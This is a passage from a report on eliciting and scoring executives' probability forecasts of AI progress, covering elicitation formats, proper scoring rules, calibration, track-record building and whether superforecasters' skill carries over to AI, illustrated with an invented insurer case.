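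The two sets of results are compatible. A range that contains the outcome more often is useful to a company even if the forecaster filled some of the bins out of politeness. But an executive may be more confident in their best guess after the exercise than before it, so the company should plan from the written probabilities and ignore how confident anyone sounds in the meeting.

Respondents can also fill the bins with chips. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a set of procedures for interviewing experts that also has group stages, includes a version called the roulette method. The respondent gets, for example, 20 chips worth 5% each and stacks them in columns above the bins. Six chips in the 300–349 column mean a 30% chance of a result in that bin. Because the chips total 100%, the respondent doesn't have to make the percentages add up. The interviewer usually fits a smooth curve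 to the stacks and shows it to the respondent, who can move chips if the curve looks wrong.

The closest large test of chips against typed or slider-based probabilities used an on-screen tool called Distribution Builder. In ten experiments with 14,553 participants, Hu and Simmons (2024), in *Different methods elicit different belief distributions*, found that it produced more accurate distributions than sliders. Slider users tended to start with the lowest bins and put too much probability there. Results were mixed for distributions with a long tail of high values, which a forecaster may need for AI when expecting modest progress but seeing some chance of a leap. *The performance comparison paper*, which tested several on-screen tools, found that people reproduced a target distribution fastest and most accurately by drawing it with click-and-drag. Reproducing a given shape is easier than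 forecasting, and neither set of experiments shows how often a manager's range would contain the outcome. Still, the results suggest that executives should draw or stack their answers instead of moving ten sliders.

### The Atlanta Fed's five scenarios

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has asked executives for probability distributions every month since 2014 in its Survey of Business Uncertainty. Respondents choose five possible outcomes for their own firm's sales or employment a year ahead and give each a probability (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2022, *Surveying business uncertainty*). The form offers no bins, so it doesn't hint at which results are plausible, but it does ask for the current level first.

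In the insurer's case, an executive might answer as follows.

| Scenario | Claims handled | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 200 | 10% |
| Low | 250 | 20% |
| Middle | 300 | 40% |
| High | 360 | 20% |
| Highest | 420 | 10% |

To get the expected result, the analyst multiplies each scenario's number of claims by its probability and adds the products, which gives 304. To measure the spread, the analyst squares each scenario's distance from 304, weights the squares by the probabilities, adds them and takes the square root, which gives a standard deviation of about 60 claims. The Atlanta Fed does the same with growth rates.

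The format is less suited to thresholds. Taken literally, the executive's answers imply the same 30% chance of at least 310 claims as of at least 350, because no scenario lies between 300 and 360. An analyst can smooth the five points into a curve, but the analyst then chooses its shape. Because the insurer's decision depends on a threshold, the insurer should ask about that threshold directly.

Executives are willing to answer the question. According to the survey's methodology guide by Altig, Barrero and colleagues (2022), the questionnaire takes about five minutes, and the organisers dropped questions about prices, costs and investment to keep it that short. About 43% of the panel answers in a typical month. Yotzov and colleagues report that the survey was collecting about 1,000 responses a month by 2026. But because every respondent gets the same format, the survey can't show whether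 executives would give better ranges in a different one.

### Order, counter-arguments and checks

Interviewers often ask for the extremes before the best guess, so that the guess doesn't become an anchor. The evidence for this precaution is thin. In one of their 2023 experiments, Hu and Simmons had 1,816 people predict the percentage of respondents with a given preference, such as Thanksgiving over Christmas. Some gave their best guess before a range or a distribution, and others gave it afterwards. The order made no significant difference to their confidence, and guesses that came first were slightly more accurate, by less than one percentage point. Asking for the extremes first takes no extra effort, but it may not fix ranges that are too narrow.

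Asking for reasons against one's view has better support. Haran and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in which people chose between two answers to a question and stated their confidence. Those who first had to consider evidence against their answer were less confident. The reasons probably have to be convincing. In Hu and Simmons' experiments, marking which outcomes were possible did not reliably lower confidence, and many of the people whose confidence did fall said they had noticed outcomes they hadn't considered. Asking "It's January 2028 and the agent handled 420 claims. How did that happen?" makes the executive come up with an explanation and then judge it, whereas "Could the agent handle 420 claims?" is easy to answer without much thought.

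An interviewer can also ask for comparisons instead of direct estimates. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool that has people make repeated choices and builds a range from the values those choices don't rule out. In four experiments comparing it with eight other methods, the tool greatly reduced overconfidence and gave more accurate best guesses. An interviewer can use the same idea without the software by asking whether the result is more likely to be above or below 300, then trying other numbers.

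*Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys* tested five formats on ordinary citizens and found that one devised by the economist Charles Manski worked well. In Manski's format, the respondent names a lowest and a highest value, then gives the chance that the result will exceed particular values in between. This suits managers because each answer is the probability of a concrete event, which is what they need to make a business decision.

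Someone has to check that the answers are coherent, whatever the format. The Atlanta Fed rescales probabilities that add up to between 95% and 105%, and reverses scenarios entered from highest to lowest. It discards answers whose total falls outside that range, whose scenarios are otherwise out of order, or that put 100% on a single outcome. If figures look unusual, staff may look up the firm or contact the respondent again. Dropping every 100% answer removes some of the most overprecise people. That is reasonable in a large survey but works poorly in a company with five executives, where an interviewer can instead ask the respondent whether there is really nothing that could make them wrong.

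### Paying for accuracy

Economists often pay participants according to a formula that rewards honest probabilities. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a popular formula on students. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the students, who knew the probability of red, only had to report it. A student who reported probability q for red won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. When the chance of red was 80%, a student who reported 80% had an 84% chance of winning the $8, while one who reported 100% had an 80% chance.

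| Reported chance of red | Chance of prize if red | Chance of prize if blue | Overall chance of prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the truth) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Under this formula, an honest answer always gives the best expected result, but a slightly dishonest one does almost as well. A student who lowers the answer from 80% to 70% loses one percentage point on average but gains 15 points if the urn is blue, which can feel like worthwhile protection against being wrong.

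Danz and colleagues told all the students that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. Students who also saw the exact odds for each possible report misreported the probability 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the true probability wasn't 50%, the rates were 53% and 20%, and false reports tended to move towards 50%. Another group learned the odds gradually from feedback, and their misreporting rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

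Studies of other payment schemes have found similar results. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) found that revealing a different formula also increased false reports, because people misunderstood it. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews many such experiments and concludes that the incentives in the most popular schemes discourage truthful answers. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* compared two complex schemes with a flat fee and found no difference in average accuracy when people reported probabilities they had been given, and the flat fee took the least time.

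Payment may still help, since Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which paid participants reported beliefs more accurately than unpaid ones. The harm came from explaining the odds in detail, and the participants were students repeating a known number, not managers forming a view about AI. Even so, the advice for a busy executive is fairly clear. The organiser should say in one sentence that the honest answer is the best answer, then spend the remaining time on the question. The formula should go in a document for anyone who wants it, as only one of the 60 students who didn't see the odds asked for the details.

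A prize is also a weak incentive inside a company. If the head of claims expects a high forecast to lead to ten job cuts in the department, a few hundred dollars for accuracy won't change the answer. Keeping individual forecasts away from the people who set budgets would probably help more. The Atlanta Fed doesn't pay its respondents. Yotzov and colleagues consider this an advantage because paid online surveys of specialised groups can attract impostors, who made up as many as 80% of respondents in one estimate. A company that buys a survey of "500 executives" should ask how the seller checked who they were.

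### An interview at the insurer

The insurer and the following interview are invented. The interviewer works in the risk team and makes no forecast. The respondent is the operations director, who has 20 minutes for the interview.

The interviewer reads out the question and the rules for settling it, and mentions that today's best agent handles 200 of the 500 claims. In the four steps, the director gives 240 as the lowest realistic result and 380 as the highest, says the result is as likely to be above 300 as below it, and is 70% confident that it will fall between 240 and 380. The simple conversion turns these answers into an 80% range of about 231 to 391, which the interviewer writes down but doesn't show the director yet.

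Next the interviewer asks the director to imagine that the agent handled only 210 claims and to explain why. The director says that vendors might chase larger customers in banking and leave their insurance products almost unchanged. The interviewer then asks about a result of 410. The director first says that it can't happen, because only 400 of the files are complete, but then remembers that today's agent already settles 10 of the 100 incomplete files. An agent that handled 90% of the complete files and 40% of the incomplete ones would reach 400. The director moves the ends of the range to 225 and 400.

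To test the upper end, the interviewer asks the director to choose between two imaginary bets with the same prize. The director wins the first if the agent handles more than 400 claims, and the second by drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. The director finds the two bets equally attractive, so 400 is a fair 90% quantile. The same test with a result below 225 checks the lower end.

Finally the interviewer asks for the chance that the agent will handle at least 350 claims, and the director says 45%. That is possible given the director's earlier answers of 50% for 300 or more and 10% for more than 400, but it leaves only 5% for results from 300 to 349 and about 35% for results from 350 to 400. When the interviewer asks why the higher band should be seven times as likely, the director has no reason and changes the answer to 30%, which makes the two bands equally likely. The interviewer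 could also have accepted 25% or 35% if the director had given a reason.

| The director's forecast | Claims | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | 225 | 45% |
| 50% quantile | 300 | 60% |
| 90% quantile | 400 | 80% |
| Chance of at least 350 claims (70%) | | 0.3 |

The forecast gives a 50% chance of reaching the break-even point of 300 claims. If the director regards 150 and 475 as the outer limits and the analyst joins the points with straight lines, the expected result is about 308 claims, or 61.5%. The software saves $1 million a year times that share, so the expected saving is $615,000 against a cost of $600,000, a gain of $15,000 a year. If the director had put the 90% quantile at 350 and changed nothing else, the expected share would have been 59%, and the purchase would have had an expected loss of $10,000 a year.

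## Scoring forecasts and building a track record

On 31 December 2027, the best agent on sale handles 390 of the invented insurer's 500 claims, or 78%. The operations director had given a 30% chance of 350 claims or more, a middle estimate of 300 and an 80% range of 225 to 400. The result was well above the middle estimate but within the range. To measure how good the forecast was overall, the company needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number.

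### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (q − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The director gave a probability of 0.3 to at least 350 claims (70%), which happened, so the forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. That is worse than the 0.25 the director would have scored by answering 50%, which scores 0.25 on every question whatever the outcome.

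The formula's main attraction is that honesty is the best strategy. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q. The score will be (1 − q)² with probability p, and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so reporting anything other than the true belief makes the expected score worse. If the director believed 30%, reporting 30% gave an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 20% would have raised it to 0.22, and reporting 0% to 0.30.

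*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) gives an example of a natural-looking rule that isn't, the plain distance between forecast and outcome. If a manager believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected distance is p + q(1 − 2p). For a belief of 30%, that is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is smallest when the manager reports 0%. A company that scored its managers this way would teach them to answer 0% or 100%.

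Kučinskas and colleagues proposed the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, as a score that decision-makers could read more easily. The director gets 30% on it and the coin flip gets 50%. They originally wrote that the index was also strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that on a single question it is 100% minus the plain distance between forecast and outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute has since published a correction. The index is fine for presenting results, but any reward should be based on the Brier score.

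The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the maximum is zero. The director scores ln 0.3 = −1.20, and the coin flip scores −0.69. This rule is also strictly proper, because the expected score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), peaks where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is at q = p.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on rare events. Suppose one executive gives a 1% chance that an agent's mistake will bring in the regulator, another gives 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and almost exactly 1, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. Anyone who had said 0% would score minus infinity, and their average could never recover. The organisers of a US flu-forecasting contest dealt with this by cutting scores off at −10, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval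 format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) notes that the cut-off makes the rule improper. For ordinary questions about AI the Brier score is the safer choice, because a careless 0% adds only one bad score to a manager's record.

### Scoring a range

The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, scores one quantile at a time. For a quantile at level τ (0.9 for the 90% quantile) with the value q, and an outcome y, it is

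τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the quantile

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below it

Lower is better. In percentage points of the sample, the director's three quantiles score as follows.

| Quantile | Director's figure | Distance from 78 | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 33 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 60 | 18 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| 90% | 80 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The unequal weights reward honest forecasts. If the director raises the 90% quantile by one point, the loss grows by 0.1 when the result is below it and shrinks by 0.9 when the result is above it. These effects balance when a result below the quantile is nine times as likely as one above it, which is what a 90% quantile means.

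The interval score does the same for a whole range. For a range from l to u that should miss with probability α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome misses the range

An 80% range has α = 0.2, so each percentage point by which the range misses the result adds a penalty of 10. The director's range of 45 to 80 contains the result, so its score is just its width, 35. A colleague's range of 55 to 65 is only 10 wide but misses by 13, so it scores 10 + 130 = 140. The colleague would have beaten the director only if the result had landed between 52.5% and 67.5%. The director's 35 is ten times the sum of the quantile losses at the two ends of the range, 3.3 + 0.2, because the interval score is a rescaled sum of those losses.

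Bracher and colleagues explain how to combine a median and ranges into a weighted interval score, which the COVID-19 Forecast Hub used to compare forecasts of deaths. With one 80% range, the score is the sum of half the median's error and a tenth of the interval score, divided by 1.5. The director gets (9 + 3.5)/1.5 = 8.3 points. If a forecast is a single number, the weighted interval score equals its error, so a manager who gives ranges can be compared fairly with one who refuses to.

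The company should score both the range and the threshold question. The agent handled 390 claims, which gave the director a Brier score of 0.49 on the threshold question. That score would have been the same at 350 claims but 0.09 at 349. A range score doesn't jump like this when the outcome changes by one claim, but it doesn't directly test the probability that the purchase depends on.

### Calibration and discrimination

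The average Brier score over many questions splits into parts that can tell a forecaster what to fix. The analyst groups together all the forecasts with the same stated probability. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, gives the formula, which with lower scores as better is

average Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of events that happened. The forecaster can't influence uncertainty. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and f. It is large when the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its success rate.

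Of the twenty invented pilot projects, 7 of 10 billing pilots and 1 of 10 legal pilots succeeded. Since eight of the twenty succeeded, uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for all three forecasters, whose results are below.

| | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (40% for every pilot) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B (70% billing, 10% legal) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C (99% billing, 60% legal) | 0.09 | 0.167 | 0.317 |

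C ranked the pilots as well as B did but scored worse than both A and a coin flip. Dropping C and keeping A based on total scores alone would be a mistake, because C's problem is easy to fix, while A's forecasts contain no more useful information.

The split needs many forecasts of the same kind of event. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) notes that the usual versions suit repeated questions such as "Will it rain tomorrow?" but are hard to apply to questions with mixed topics and dates. A firm that asks about claims one month and chip prices the next can still average the Brier scores, but it should be cautious about using the parts to diagnose a forecaster's strengths and weaknesses.

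### Skill against a baseline

A raw score says little until someone compares it with what a simple method would have scored. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always gives the average rate has a Brier score of 0.25. Where it rains on one day in ten, the same lazy method gets 0.09. A score of 0.10 is therefore excellent in the wet place and worse than useless in the dry one. The usual correction is a skill score:

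skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A skill of zero means the forecaster did no better than the baseline. Measured against A, forecaster B has a skill of 38% and C has −32%. MacKay warns that even these ratios don't allow a fair comparison between scores from different sets of questions, so everyone in a firm should answer the same ones.

How impressive the result looks depends on the baseline. At the insurer, "no change" means a forecast of 40%, which misses by 38 points, and the director's 8.3 is less than a quarter of that. But beating "no change" is not much of an achievement in a field where agents improve every few months. A continued trend is harder to beat, and the company should write it down before the outcome is known. Manokhin, in the practitioners' journal Foresight (2026), proposes a free baseline for probabilistic forecasts in general. The proposal is in the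 spirit of "forecast value added", business forecasters' term for the improvement that a person or a step in the process makes over a naive method.

Beating a good baseline is hard. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes a public forecasting test for AI systems, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and entrants see the market's price from ten days before their deadline. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries, nearly all of them AI systems, with the market price on the deadline itself. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The comparison was slightly unfair because entrants hadn't seen the deadline price. But of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 also scored no better than a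 forecaster who copied the older price.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. On the Brier Index, they scored about 52% without it, hardly better than always answering 50%, and about 68% with it. Copying the price would have scored 71%. Someone who saw only the 68% would have credited the models with accuracy that came from the market price. Similarly, if the interviewer shows executives a trend line before they answer, they deserve credit only for how much their forecasts improve on it.

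### How slowly a record builds

MacKay compares two forecasters on questions whose true probability is 50%. One forecaster knows the true probabilities, and the other is always ten points off. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and about a 2% chance after 400. MacKay won the University of York mathematics department's 2010 World Cup contest by 0.002 over 64 matches, and attributes the win to luck.

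A company can calculate in advance how many questions it needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for comparing two AI models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two executives:

number of questions = (z × standard deviation ÷ gap)²

The standard deviation measures how much the difference between the two people's scores varies from question to question. Suppose it is 0.15 and the true gap in their average Brier scores is 0.02, which is roughly what being 14 percentage points off on every question adds to a forecaster's score. With z = 1.96, the usual standard for significance, the company needs 216 questions, and even that gives it only a 50% chance of detecting the gap. For an 80% chance, z is 2.8 and the number is about 440. An insurer that asks twenty questions a year would need eleven years to reach 216.

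*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether AI systems forecast better after seeing one another's work, using 202 questions. In one set-up, the error fell by 0.020, which was statistically significant. In another, it fell by 0.022, which was not significant because the changes varied twice as much from question to question.

All these figures assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. If 2027 is a fast year for AI, agents will handle more claims, write more code and answer more customer calls than expected, and the more optimistic of two executives will win on nearly every question. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026), a paper on professional esports, uses a standard formula from survey sampling for this:

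effective number of questions = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between questions. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 carry about as much information as three independent questions (20/6.7). Adding more doesn't help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3. Miller found a similar effect in a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, where accounting for the grouping tripled the margin of error.

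Spreading the questions over time helps. If the insurer asks five a year for four years, and the correlation is 0.3 within a year and zero between years, the same twenty questions give about as much information as nine independent ones. Zero is optimistic, since a boom can last longer than a year. It also helps to include some questions that don't depend on the general pace of AI, such as whether a particular vendor will finish a promised product on time.

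A record also has to show that the forecasts came before the outcomes. Jyotish, also in Foresight, suggests timestamping each one on the Bitcoin blockchain. For an insurer, emailing each forecast to the auditor is enough.

### Ways to learn sooner

Short-dated questions give faster feedback. The insurer could ask each quarter how many of 50 new claims the best agent will handle three months later, and have four results within the first year. In *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of studies by the forecasting platform Metaculus, several winning builders of forecasting bots recommend practicing on quick questions. But an executive can do well over three months just by knowing what today's agents can do, while a two-year forecast requires judging how fast they will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the relationship between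 short-run and medium-run accuracy as an open question.

A company can also learn more about a forecaster's skill from each question by asking for quantiles. In simulations for *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, it took fewer quantile questions than probability questions to identify a forecaster's skill. This makes sense because the company can compare a result of 390 claims with every quantile the director gave, while for the threshold question it can record only a yes.

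An organiser can score answers about past events immediately. Executives can be asked for 80% ranges on existing figures they haven't seen, such as how many of the 500 claims an agent from two years ago can handle. Twenty such questions in one afternoon will expose serious overprecision. Questions about the past are much less useful for testing foresight about AI, because everyone now knows roughly how the last two years went. Forecasting software has the same problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that asked language models to pretend they didn't know the outcomes, and found a 52% gap in Brier scores. The synthesis recommends testing models only on events after a strict cut-off date.

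Another shortcut is to test the person. Superforecasters originally qualified through forecasting seasons that lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour alternative that combines reasoning tasks with some real forecasting questions. Test scores explain 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide range of events, and the top fifth of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters.

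That is a remarkable result for an hour's work, but a third of actual superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile, so a strict pass mark would reject many good forecasters. A participant in the original superforecasting project reviewed an earlier version in a post also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. The reviewer reports that the reasoning tasks alone explained only about 40% of the variance, and that the test was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. The forecasting questions also take a month or more to resolve. The test measures general ability, such as noticing that 9 in 100 is less than 1 in 10, not knowledge of how claims files go wrong. Five executives may also be more alike in general ability than the people in the study, which would make the test less useful for distinguishing between them. The insurer could reasonably use it to decide who needs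 help, but not whose forecast to discard.

When questions won't resolve soon, or ever, an organiser can score people by how close their forecasts are to the average forecast of a large group, or by how well they predict what the group will say. A good crowd's forecast of 70% can be closer to the true probability than the eventual yes or no, so scoring against it adds less noise. In a study of 894 people, *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* found that such scores identified ability more efficiently than scores based on outcomes.

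The method fails when the crowd is wrong in one direction. If the insurer's other four executives all expect about 55%, the one who says 78% gets the worst score in the company, even if that forecast is more accurate. Metaculus ran into a related problem when it tuned a bot's instructions to match its crowd's forecasts. The tuned version matched the crowd better than the original, but in a live tournament it averaged 2.76 points a question against the original's 4.71. A company that scores forecasts by agreement should use an outside crowd and treat the scores as provisional until some outcomes are known.

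### Hits, partials and misses

Most public forecasts about AI come without probabilities, so these formulas don't apply to them. The best-kept record of such forecasts is in the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The report publicly grades its old predictions, gives a reason for each verdict, and never edits the wording. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025.

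That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partials earn half credit and 67% if they very generously earn full credit. The choice matters even more for the ten predictions from 2025, which had 2 hits and 5 partials. Their hit rate is 20% if partials earn nothing and 45% if they earn half credit. The writers grade themselves, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partials.

Even with perfect grading, the hit rate doesn't show how good the predictions were. As the writers say, a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of their predictions concern unusual events, and someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well without telling anyone anything. A 48% hit rate is excellent calibration if the writers privately gave each prediction a 50% chance, but poor if they were 80% sure. Adding a probability to each prediction would have taken a few seconds and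 shown how well calibrated they were.

Most of the misses were wrong about timing rather than direction. In 2018, for example, the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They marked it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. The strict grade is fair, because a manager signing a two-year contract can't rely on a prediction that comes true three years late. Quantiles for the date would have shown how much delay the writers thought possible.

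### Correcting later forecasts

A forecaster who errs in a consistent way is still useful, because the company can adjust the next forecast. When C says 99%, the record suggests planning on 70%. A smoother method, called Platt scaling, fits a single rule to all of someone's past probabilities. Suppose an executive's 90% forecasts come true 75% of the time. The odds should have been 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, so the rule is to take the square root of the odds. This turns 80% (4 to 1) into 67% (2 to 1) and leaves 50% unchanged. Metaculus found that this kind of recalibration improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, nearly as much as the gap between two people that takes hundreds of questions to detect.

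Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, applies the idea to human experts. Its experts expected too many bad events in past surveys, so *A Partial Democratic Rebound* (2026) adjusts their median forecasts with a model fitted to earlier medians and outcomes. In the July 2026 survey, the group also asked what would follow if certain events took place. It suspects these conditional forecasts are also too pessimistic, but left them uncorrected because it had no earlier ones to fit a model to.

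The insurer is closer to this second situation. The director's middle estimate was 18 points too low, but one error from one year is too little evidence for adding 18 points to the next forecast. The same correction would also turn a forecast of 85% into an impossible 103%. Even if all five executives were too low, their errors share a cause, the speed of AI progress, so they count for little more than one. It makes more sense to ask the director what went wrong, and to adjust by formula only after the same kind of error recurs over several separate years. The company should also keep the original forecasts on file, since an executive who learns that someone will add ten points may subtract ten first.

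### Scores inside a company

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the reward is proportional to the score. Suppose the company pays a bonus for any Brier score below 0.1. An executive who thinks an event has a 40% chance of happening, and forecasts 40%, will score either 0.16 or 0.36 and miss the bonus. If the executive forecasts 30% instead, the score will be 0.09 if the event doesn't happen, so the executive expects a 60% chance of getting the bonus.

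Prizes for first place cause similar problems. In York's 2010 contest, MacKay was leading with a few matches left and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. These nearly matched the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up had been submitting all along. Players who are behind have the opposite incentive and gamble on extreme forecasts. Collecting every forecast before the first result stops people from reacting to the standings, but bold forecasters still have an advantage. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* notes that counting someone's best rankings or top-ten finishes rewards overconfidence, which wins more often over a few questions even though it loses in the long run.

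Managers may also resent being scored, and with small samples their objection is reasonable. If the true chance of reaching 350 claims was 30%, a manager who forecast exactly that would still get the director's score of 0.49 three times in ten, which would look like incompetence on an appraisal form. A manager who fears this can move the forecast towards 50%, as some of the students in Danz and colleagues' experiment did, and the company then loses the manager's real estimate.

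It is probably better to show each executive their own scores in private, report only the group's results to the board, and keep both out of pay and promotion decisions. The scoring also needs a rule for skipped questions, or people will answer only the easy ones. ForecastBench fills each missing forecast with 50% and leaves entrants off its leaderboard if they answer fewer than 95% of the questions. With five executives, the risk team can ask for the missing answer.

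## Whether forecasting skill carries over to AI

A company can ask superforecasters, who already have a track record, instead of waiting years for its executives to build one. Most superforecasters earned theirs on elections, wars and treaties, and few are AI specialists. Hiring them to answer a question about AI makes sense only if forecasting is a general skill that works as well on new technology as on geopolitics.

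### The Good Judgment Project's amateurs

The idea comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led with funding from a US intelligence research agency. *Superforecasting reality check* (Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 5,000 volunteers answered mostly geopolitical questions over four years for a small annual payment, and that 260 of them became superforecasters. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of the tournament.

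With that many volunteers, some will reach the top 2% by luck, but they should fall back the following year. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Mellers and others in which superforecasters stayed accurate for several years, so luck can't be the main explanation. Personal ability may not fully explain their accuracy. The project's leaders also credited motivation and "enriched environments", which a company doesn't get by hiring a single superforecaster.

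The project is best known for beating professional intelligence analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, attributes that win to the project's best formula for combining forecasts. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well, and a plain average of the project's forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' forecasts. The review found only one study, unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the difference was about 3%. So even in geopolitics, the safer claim is that skilled amateurs roughly match experts.

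Choosing forecasters by their record has better support. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that small groups of proven forecasters beat larger, ordinary crowds, whether they traded in a market or answered polls, and recommends that managers find and use such groups. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million prediction-market contracts in twelve fields and found the market probabilities highly calibrated. But traders choose which markets to enter, so this doesn't show that people who forecast elections well also forecast technology well.

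Katsagounos and colleagues tested whether an ordinary organisation could find its own superforecasters. They recruited 314 people from one EU country, mostly from universities and the public sector, and offered free training worth €650 to those who finished. Over nine months, 195 people answered nearly all of 14 geopolitical questions. To qualify as a superforecaster, a participant had to be in the top 2% on at least five of the first six questions and then on at least six of the other eight. Three people passed the first stage, and two of them passed the second. With a cut-off of the top quarter instead, 38 people qualified.

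The paper treats two qualifiers as strong evidence because the odds of anyone passing by chance are tiny. That calculation assumes that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next. But the best Brier score on a yes-or-no question goes to whoever put the highest probability on what happened. One question was whether the United States would ask to leave the UN climate convention by 30 May 2017. It didn't, and someone who answers 0% to every question of that kind will keep getting the best score as long as nothing unusual happens. The test can't distinguish that habit from good judgment, and the habit would lead to bad forecasts in a field where unusual things keep happening.

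If the five executives at the insurer in the invented example resemble Katsagounos and colleagues' recruits, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them belongs in the top 2%. More encouragingly for managers, 40% of the recruits with 16 to 20 years of work experience made the top-quarter group, against 8% of those with none. The subgroups were small, though, and 40% was the highest figure among several experience bands.

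### Four surprises from the 2022 tournament

The first large test on AI was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. A total of 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease forecast 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

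| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The figures are easiest to interpret as the chance each group gave to progress at least this fast. A calibrated group's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, averaging about 50%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off on all four.

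The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the four results are linked. If they were independent, a calibrated group would see all four come out at 20.1% or below about once in 600 tries. But all four measure language models or their close relatives over the same three years, and two are about competition mathematics. If they are one surprise that the institute measured four times, a calibrated forecaster would be this far off about one time in ten. The true odds are somewhere between these, so the result is decent evidence that superforecasters misjudged AI, but much weaker evidence than four separate misses.

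The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile. So executives shouldn't expect a good degree alone to make them forecast as well as either group.

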